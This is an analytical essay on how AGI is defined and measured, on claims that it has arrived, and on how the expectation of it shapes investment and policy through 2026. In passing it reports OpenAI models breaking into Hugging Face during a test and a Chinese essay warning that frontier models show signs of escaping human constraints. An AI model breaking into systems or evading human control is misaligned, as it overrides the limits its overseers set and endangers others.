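In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as AI that can match a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results, and made each worth 10 points. Their group included both Yoshua Bengio, who takes the risks of AGI very seriously, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models.

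| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing new memories, because they could not keep learning from experience after training. Developers work around this by letting a model read a very long text, such as a whole set of program files, each time it starts a job. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. The website for their definition lists scores only for these two models, so the totals are dated and provide little evidence about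 the systems of late 2026.

A fixed list of abilities prevents a company from dropping those its model lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) acknowledges this advantage, but points out that the definition does not specify whether a system may wait for a human to prompt it. The tests are also designed for English speakers, leave out physical skills and do not directly predict how many jobs a system could automate.

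In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different list of ten abilities, which gives more weight to social understanding and to a system's knowledge of its own limits. They would test systems on secret questions, give the same questions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and publish a profile of each system's strengths and weaknesses without combining them into a single score. Researchers cannot yet do all of this, because good tests of attention, learning and social understanding are mostly missing.

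### How the formula decides the verdict

Two people can agree on a system's score for every ability and still disagree about whether it is close to AGI. Suppose a system reaches 100% of the human level on nine of ten equally weighted abilities and 0% on the tenth, long-term memory. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, adds the scores and divides by ten:

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

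(100^9 × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

The forgetful system's AGI score is 90% using the arithmetic mean and 0% using the geometric mean. A system that scored 80% on everything would get 80% using either mean, so the choice of mean would determine which system ranked higher.

The arithmetic mean lets excellence in one ability make up for failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that human abilities depend on one another, and that a system with no memory or no reasoning is not general, however good its other abilities are. But the geometric mean can be too sensitive to small improvements. If the forgetful system's memory improved from 0% to 1%, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to about 63%, although a user might not notice the difference.

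Fourati applied several formulas to GPT-5's scores. The arithmetic mean was 58%, a point above the published total, and the geometric mean was 16%. The geometric mean would have been 0% if he had not replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. His own measure averages over a range of formulas, from lenient to strict, and gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He notes that these figures are closer to the models' scores on some difficult reasoning tests, but results from two models are only weak support for his measure.

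The right formula depends on what the score is for. An employer who hopes to replace a project manager should care about the system's weakest ability, because a manager who forgets every conversation can't do the job. A government worried about biological weapons should look at the strongest relevant ability, which an average could hide. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, and say that such systems could arrive before or after it. They also warn that a total score of 90% would be misleading if the system had no long-term memory, and recommend publishing the profile of abilities alongside the total.

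### The claim that AGI has arrived

Early in 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level general intelligence. They started by defining this as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They added that a machine should not have to do every cognitive task or know everything in a field, because no human can. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and they wanted to judge machines the same way.

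Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California San Diego. The lowest requires ordinary conversation, and in one experiment people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The middle tier requires expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans make. They concluded that leading models had passed the two lower tiers, and that this was more than people ask of one another.

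Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collects replies from philosophers. Daniel Story found the definition unstable because it measures machines by what humans can do, yet Chen and colleagues call it a bias towards humans when critics say that some human tasks need a body. Tim Maudlin objected that a table listing a good reply to every possible input could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He thinks people are right to consider how an answer was produced, because they know that other humans have brains like their own.

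Maudlin's objection, like Searle's to strong AI, matters more to what people might owe a machine than to most regulation. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and finds more fault with their question than with their answer.

Reliability is a more practical worry. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar settings, and that high test scores do not establish it. In one comparison they cite, language models often gave news sources the same ratings as human judges. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently. A system that usually gives the same answers as people but reaches them differently may fail where a person would not. Employers and regulators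 need to know this whether or not they call the system AGI.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discounted AI's proofs of some open problems in mathematics. They thought the proofs mostly recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. This view is much harder to defend now.

### What AI can do in late 2026

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

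How long an AI can work alone depends on how reliable it has to be. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80%. It also reports that an AI left in charge of a shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in four months, having fallen behind with the rent and approved staff leave too readily.

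Test results are just as uneven. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office work. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in an unfamiliar game without explaining the rules, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, but they admit this is a little like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

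Models are weaker still at open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI challenged models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged neither result acceptable.

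| Definition of AGI | What it requires | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (2007) | Reward across all computable environments | No threshold, and nobody can compute the score |
| Competent AGI (2023) | The median skilled adult's level on most tasks | Depends on the list of tasks and how reliable the system must be |
| Ten human abilities (2025) | 100% of a well-educated adult's level | Not reached by GPT-5; no official score for newer models |
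| Chen and colleagues (2026) | The breadth and depth of an individual human | Already reached |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to the AGI era when GPT-6 Astra came out, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 said it did not claim the model was AGI. Someone who thinks AGI must be able to run a business or a research programme could reasonably conclude from the same results as Huang that it is some way off.

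*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible, because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. This argument assumes that engineers must model such a system before a machine can match what it does. But language models learned to translate and to prove theorems although nobody had an adequate model of how people do either. The argument may still hold for a definition that requires a working copy of the human mind, but none of the definitions in the table requires one.

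### Six traps

Some researchers think the trouble with AGI goes beyond definition. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI is a bad goal for the field to steer by. Their group includes Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had argued that present AI could add to existential risk. They describe six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

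- The illusion of consensus arises when people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Chen and colleagues meant human-like breadth by AGI, while OpenAI's Charter refers to economically valuable work.
- "Supercharging bad science" means that vague concepts let researchers claim more than they have tested. One group took a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination", without showing that it resembled the human faculty.
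- "Presuming value-neutrality" means presenting a choice of values as a technical matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give universal intelligence as an example. Its inventors called it objective, but someone still has to decide that reward in simple environments is what counts.
- In a goal lottery, luck or money decides which goals the field adopts. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while companies poured money into expert systems, and powerful parallel chips later helped the networks to recover.
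- "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions. A company that offers one model for every purpose can avoid asking whether it should rank job applicants, and the employer and the rejected applicant find out later.
- "Normalized exclusion" means leaving out people whose knowledge would improve the work. In 2015 image software labelled Black people as gorillas, a fault that a wider range of developers and testers might have caught before release.

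These problems are real, but most of them can arise without the pursuit of AGI. Researchers chased scores on image-recognition tests in the 2010s, when few of them were thinking about general intelligence, and the image software that insulted Black users was narrow. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say only that AGI makes the traps worse. They support this with examples and argument, but do not compare groups that pursue AGI with similar groups that do not. Their case is most convincing for the illusion of consensus, which the announcements of September 2026 illustrate well, and for generality debt, which grows with the breadth of a system.

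They recommend that researchers state goals specifically enough for others to check whether a system meets them, such as "miss fewer cancers on breast scans" rather than "reach human level". They also recommend that the field pursue many goals by many methods, and divide its computing power more evenly among them. Finally, they say that users, experts from other disciplines, people who label data and people affected by the results should help choose the goals.

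### In defence of the goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject the view that better definitions could avoid the traps while keeping AGI as the goal. They grant that Morris and colleagues made some progress by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and they do not rule out more. They give three reasons for their position. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it unites the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the words "intelligence" and "general" raise such high expectations that even careful researchers would feed the hype. Third, people pursuing a machine tend to forget whom it is for.

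They suggest that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This is a better aim than AGI, but it is vaguer and does not meet their own demand for specific goals. They reply that there are established ways to find out whether a product meets people's needs. Even so, OpenAI's Charter shows that the company could accept this goal without changing its plans.

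Burnell and colleagues defend the pursuit of AGI by its possible benefits, such as faster scientific discovery, and treat the lack of a clear measure as a reason to develop one. There is also some evidence that aiming for breadth works, because training on very varied text produced abilities that nobody had built separately. However, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson complains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "AGI" made everyone else's work look frivolous, although narrow projects such as game-playing programs later helped to advance machine intelligence. This history supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' case for many approaches, but it does not show that AGI should be excluded from the goals.

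Researchers also disagree about whether human intelligence is general at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that it is not, and that researchers should aim for specialised systems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper responds that real people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both may be right, since Hassabis is describing ideal conditions and the paper is describing actual ones. If humans are specialists, "general" is a poor name for human-level AI, but a machine that matched the full range of human abilities would have the same effects whatever it was called.

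### Whether AGI would be a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that reaching AGI would matter much in itself, however it is defined. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects, because a technology changes society through diffusion, as organisations slowly find uses for it and rearrange their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. On this view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would not call for any particular government action.

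*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* makes a compatible point, that a general technology transforms a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, though that estimate is based on what earlier systems could do. Brockman's announcement also fits the argument, because no duty in the laws on general-purpose models depended on whether he was right.

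However, diffusion is much less of an obstacle when the user is the AI company itself. Hendrycks and colleagues define "recursive AI" as a system that can do all the work of AI research and development without human help and produce much better successors. A company with such a system would not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt it, and could produce several generations of improvements while an ordinary firm was still installing the first. Slow experiments, limited computing power and the diminishing returns that Thorstad describes could all slow this improvement, and Epoch AI's results suggest that the models it tested were well short of recursive AI.

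Even if recursive AI is a real threshold, it is a different one from AGI, since Good's intelligence explosion needs only skill at designing machines. Some accidents and attacks can also happen before AI is widely adopted. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer could use them, and a terrorist needs only one copy of a model that can design a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slow economic change, but it is less reassuring about particular dangerous abilities.

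### Contested concepts in ethics

People may not agree on a definition of AGI for a long time, if ever. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say the same about privacy and fairness. They cite work that calls privacy an "essentially contested concept", one whose meaning people will go on disputing, and that regards this as an advantage because it lets the idea adapt to new technology.

Fairness has several exact definitions that can conflict. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for jobs through the hiring tool, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men are qualified. If the tool shortlists exactly the qualified people, it treats equally qualified applicants alike, but it selects 60% of the women and only 40% of the men. To select half of each group, it would have to turn away ten qualified women and shortlist ten unqualified men. People can reasonably disagree about which result is fair, but nobody concludes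 that ethics should stop discussing fairness. Excluding concepts because people disagree about them would remove two of the most common principles from AI ethics guidelines.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as the goal of a field, not to contested topics in themselves. The comparison with privacy and fairness supports their objection. People can be owed privacy and fairness, so a dispute about what these mean is also a dispute about how to treat people. AGI is a level of ability, and a company can reach it by choosing an easier definition without treating anyone better.

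The comparison also suggests how law can handle a contested concept. Data protection laws define "personal data" and attach duties to it without settling what privacy is, and the EU did something similar when it used training compute as a sign of generality. A rule that took effect when a system became AGI would leave companies and officials arguing over what "AGI" means. A legislature worried about automated research could instead specify a test of whether a system can complete a research project without human help, and require approval before a company uses a system that passes.

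## How the expectation of AGI directs investment and policy

Investors and governments have acted on the prospect of AGI without an agreed definition of it. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, joined Donald Trump to launch Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes Son as saying that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Nobody could check that forecast, but it helped to justify construction that could begin at once.

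### How a promise gathers support

The sociology of expectations is the study of how forecasts about a technology affect what people do now. Its central idea, as Barkett explains in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), is that promising a technology can create conditions that make the promise more likely to come true. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone with a reputation in the field promises a technology.
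2. The promise attracts money, skilled people and legitimacy, meaning a general sense that the project is respectable.
3. These make the promise more credible. Better-equipped engineers get better results, and outsiders assume that so many investors must know something.
4. Others have to respond. A rival that doubts the promise must still consider what happens if it comes true, and a government that ignores it risks falling behind.
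5. Their responses look like further evidence that the technology is coming, which attracts more money and people.

Moore's law is a familiar example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers began to plan their research around the prediction because each expected its competitors to keep pace with it. Their planning helped keep the prediction true for decades.

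In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that language models improved predictably as they grew, and ChatGPT's success two years later made bigger promises easier to believe. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and other companies increased their own spending. People who fear AGI can also strengthen the expectation that it will arrive, since a demand to stop it implies that it may be close.

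A promise can attract support in this way whether or not it is true. A good vaccine, for example, needs money and staff before anyone knows that it works. So finding these steps in the history of AGI is not evidence that AGI is impossible. But expectation cannot make every technology work, as decades of investment in fusion power have shown.

### Two studies of AGI promises

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines statements and documents from people who lead or promote work on AGI. It uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Because these promises are nearly impossible to check, they can attract money for much longer than ordinary hype, which exaggerates what a product will soon do and fades when the product disappoints.

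He sorts the uncertainties that sustain these promises into nine kinds. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. He argues that venture capitalists, who buy shares in risky young companies, benefit from this vagueness because a technology that might do anything can appeal to almost any investor.

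This is a theoretical paper, and the statements in it illustrate the theory more than they test it. Belsunces Gonçalves does not explain how he chose them, and he does not examine any investor's decisions. He treats promises of abundance, warnings of extinction, calls for regulation and calls for freedom from regulation as parts of the same hype, so it is hard to think of anything an AI executive could say about AGI that would count against the theory.

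He also misdates the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, placing it six days after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the US Senate. It came almost eight weeks before the testimony. Some of the forecasts he cites can be checked, at least partly. Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Demis Hassabis expected it to begin arriving in 2030. If nothing resembling AGI exists by 2035, that will count against both forecasts.

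Barkett studied only two texts, but studied them closely. Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words, in September 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, the following month. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a method of reading that looks at how wording and omissions support the position of whoever is writing. He found that both essays do four things:

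- They disclaim the role of prophet and then prophesy. Amodei criticises leaders who talk as if they were bringing salvation, before predicting that AI could cure most diseases and double the human lifespan.
- They make AI's arrival seem inevitable. Altman describes the "Intelligence Age" as the successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, which hides the decisions that companies and investors made along the way.
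- They admit risks without letting them change the conclusion. Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, then says in the same sentence that the benefits are too great to pass up.
- They make AI companies seem indispensable without discussing their competitors, revenue or investors.

The last finding is the easiest for a reader to verify. It is also the most useful, because it identifies something the essays should have disclosed. Two essays cannot establish Barkett's larger claim, that the two companies' position pushes their leaders to write this way whatever their personalities. If the head of a drug company or a railway wrote about the future the same way, the pattern would apply to chief executives in general. Barkett proposes extending the comparison to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which would help, though a comparison with other industries would help more.

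Barkett adds that a close reading cannot show whether anyone believed the essays. An investor may have skipped them and read the accounts instead. Later events also fit his description less well. In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). People who thought the future inevitable would have little reason to propose limits on it. Barkett could reply, correctly, that the proposal still gives the companies a central part in deciding.

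### The AGI clause

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which suits investors well. Employers pay workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, so a company that could do most of that work would have an enormous market. For several years, the term "AGI" also had legal consequences in a contract.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows OpenAI's contract with Microsoft through OpenAI's public statements. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The clause was meant to stop one company's shareholders from owning something that OpenAI had promised to everyone.

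But because "AGI" is a vague term, the clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible. The companies dealt with this in a 2023 agreement that defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. Apple earned more than $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, largely from iPhone sales. A narrow AI product could in principle pass the test, and a machine with every human ability would fail it if competition kept prices low. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

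The panel apparently never had to meet for that purpose. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. Quartz (2026) reports that the rate stayed at 20%, that the total is now capped, and that the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI.

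A little over four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, whose decision could have affected some of Microsoft's rights. By September the remark had no such consequence. The clause's history suggests that OpenAI and Microsoft took AGI seriously enough to bargain over it, then found it easier to do business without the clause.

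### What investors are paying for

An investor does not have to think AGI likely in order to bet on it. The expected value of a bet is the probability of winning multiplied by the payout. Suppose someone puts $1 million into a company that will return 100 times the stake if it builds AGI, and nothing if it fails:

- With a 2% chance of success, the expected value is 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million, twice the stake.
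- With a 0.5% chance, it is 0.005 × $100 million = $0.5 million, half the stake.

The bet breaks even if the chance of building AGI is 1%. The investment is excellent at 2% and terrible at 0.5%, but nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish those chances for a machine that has never existed. A persuasive speech that changes an investor's estimate by a percentage point or two can therefore redirect a great deal of money.

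Venture capital funds make many long-shot bets so that one success can pay for the failures. With 100 unrelated bets that each have a 2% chance of success, a fund has about an 87% chance of at least one success. But bets on several AGI companies are closely related, because all of them may fail if current methods cannot produce AGI.

The chance of a 100-fold return also belongs mostly to early investors. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion. It later filed confidentially to go public, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives its valuation as $852 billion. A 100-fold return on that price would require a company worth about $85 trillion, most of the world's annual output. A tenfold return is easier to imagine, but its chance must exceed 10% for the bet to be profitable on average. Ignoring dilution from new shares, investors from 2025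 had nearly tripled their money on paper before anyone had to establish whether OpenAI would build AGI. Investors can profit from the expectation of AGI alone if they sell their shares to others who hold it.

Present products offer a simpler explanation for much of the investment. The company with a 0.5% chance of a 100-fold return might also have a separate 40% chance of tripling the investor's money by selling chatbots and programming tools. This raises the expected value from 0.5 to 1.7 times the stake. The ordinary business accounts for 1.2 of that, so an investor who dismisses AGI altogether could still buy the shares.

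Anthropic's ordinary business has become large. The company reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of the quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and the operating loss was $567 million.

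Anthropic's spending commitments are harder to explain by current sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the $895.4 billion total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, or a little over three years if revenue quadrupled. Because the commitments extend over many years, they make sense if Anthropic's managers expect a few more years of rapid growth, whether or not they believe in AGI.

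The two explanations are hard to separate because the same general models serve both purposes. A bank may buy a model to check contracts, and the income helps pay for training the next one. Internal forecasts showing how much of the expected revenue depends on machines replacing whole occupations would be better evidence. Without them, it is reasonable to say that the expectation of AGI increased investment in AI, but not that it accounts for most of that investment.

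### Proposals that name AGI or superintelligence

Governments have received several proposals that deal explicitly with AGI. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, which is made up of the Assembly's former presidents (dw2, *Governance of the transition to AGI*, 2025), convened an expert panel on AGI, chaired by Jerome Glenn, who runs a futures-research network. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the panel's report that May. The panel wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider an international observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a UN agency.

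The General Assembly has adopted none of these. That August it created a scientific panel and a global dialogue, but both deal with AI in general, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Governments had already agreed in 2024 to create both bodies, so they did not result from the report on AGI. Glenn briefed the former presidents again in May 2026. In an interview described in Di Berardo's *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (2026), he argued that superintelligence was already showing signs of emerging and that little time remained to prepare.

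Some US officials have wanted the country to reach AGI before anyone else. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The promise of AGI forced a response here because the commission could justify the programme by the risk that China would get there first, without having to show that AGI was close.

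Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected a few months later that China would notice such a programme and might sabotage it. Congress has not created one. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with a comparison to the Manhattan Project, but its stated goal is to speed up science with AI, not to build AGI. He still describes AI as a race, and told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

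Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and halt development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity.

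The bill's weakness is its definition of the systems it would ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, includes systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. This is broader than the ban described in news reports, which covers only systems that exceed human cognitive ability, and it includes what most people mean by AGI. If Chen and colleagues are right that AI already has human-level general intelligence, the bill would ban some existing models. The lawmakers also propose to ban "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons. These are easier to test for, but a system can have them without general intelligence, and a ban on the ability to deceive might cover ordinary chatbots.

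Sanders's bill to ban AI "superintelligence" has not passed and is unlikely to in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. On the day the sponsors unveiled the bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

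Companies have also begun to study policy for a world with AGI. Google DeepMind advertised in January 2026 for a Chief AGI Economist. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) quotes the company calling the economy one of the "most critical and least understood" questions about such a world. For example, many governments depend heavily on taxing wages, so if AGI replaced workers, they would lose revenue just as the unemployed needed more help. It is sensible to plan for this, but a company that hopes to build AGI should not be the main source of advice about the problem.

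In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Although the essay has no legal force, it complicates the case of Americans who argue that they must race because China will never worry about safety.

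| Proposal | What it asks for | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-China commission, November 2024 | A national programme to acquire AGI | Congress has not created it |
| Expert panel to the former UN presidents, May 2025 | A special session, convention and possible agency on AGI | Not adopted; the Assembly created bodies on AI in general |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Not passed |
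| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | An agreement among companies to limit superintelligence | A proposal only |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Attention to loss of control and extinction | A warning without legal force |

None of these proposals has become binding law, and the laws that cover the most capable models do not use the term AGI. The expectation of AGI has probably influenced what governments build and subsidise more than what they prohibit.

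### Whether future benefits can excuse present harms

Nordmann meant his example, in which doubters of anti-ageing research are complicit in murder, to sound absurd. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar claim seriously. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes him arguing that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was "a form of murder".

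A more careful version of this argument is that AGI could cure diseases and end poverty, and that people should accept the harms of building it because the benefits would be far larger. This argument deserves a serious answer because someone with an incurable disease has a strong interest in faster research, which critics of AI companies do not always mention. But its premises about probability, distribution and consent can each be challenged.

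#### Probability

Anyone who uses expected value to defend racing to build AGI must also count the expected harm from hurrying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that current work will lead to AGI, and that AGI would save 10 million lives a year. Getting it a month earlier would save about 83,000 lives on average (0.1 × 10 million ÷ 12), which would justify considerable sacrifices. But suppose hurrying also adds one chance in 10,000 to the risk of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, nearly ten times the gain. These numbers are invented, and a small change in the extinction risk could reverse the answer.

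The calculation also has to concern the specific harm that someone wants to excuse. Leaving a qualified woman off a shortlist does not bring a cure for cancer any closer, and a company can fix its hiring tool and continue its research. Paying data labellers better would cost very little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars committed. Electricity is different because training large models requires a lot of it. Hanna and Bender cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, for the view that people should not worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. That would be a reasonable bet only if AGI were likely to arrive in time and people then did what it recommended. Engineers already know many ways to cut emissions, but governments have been slow to use them.

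#### Distribution

Economists distinguish between a change that leaves nobody worse off and one whose winners could compensate the losers. If automation earns a firm's owners $10 million and costs 100 clerks $50,000 each, the owners could repay the clerks in full and keep $5 million. But unless someone makes the owners pay, each clerk is left $50,000 poorer. "The benefits outweigh the harms" is true of both kinds of change, so the clerks have good reason to ask which kind is meant.

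Some technology leaders have suggested how everyone might share in the gains. Altman has proposed "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of an AI system's computing power. Andreessen expects AI to "crash wages" but also to make consumer goods almost free. Even if he is right about goods, rent depends partly on land, which AI cannot make more plentiful. Barkett points out that both executives' essays present people in poor countries as beneficiaries, though these people had no part in deciding what to build. They might gain more than anyone from cheap medicine, but predicting that they will benefit does not guarantee them access to it, and their need for medicine is a reason to provide that guarantee.

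#### Consent

A patient may accept a dangerous experimental drug for the chance of a cure, because she bears the risk and can refuse. People who lose work to AI or live beside a new power station have not volunteered, and people who use a chatbot have not thereby approved a plan to replace most human labour. Defenders of the race can reply that no society asks every citizen to approve a new technology, and that a universal veto would have stopped vaccines and railways. This is a good reply to a demand for individual consent, but democracies consent collectively, through laws and public decisions that could go either way. Collective consent requires a public body that can refuse permission, which is part of what Sanders and Casar want to create.

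The argument for accepting harms is therefore strongest when the research cannot avoid them, the people harmed will share the gains, and an accountable government has decided to permit them. It gives little support to a company that tells people to put up with a faulty product.

### Accountability and the race

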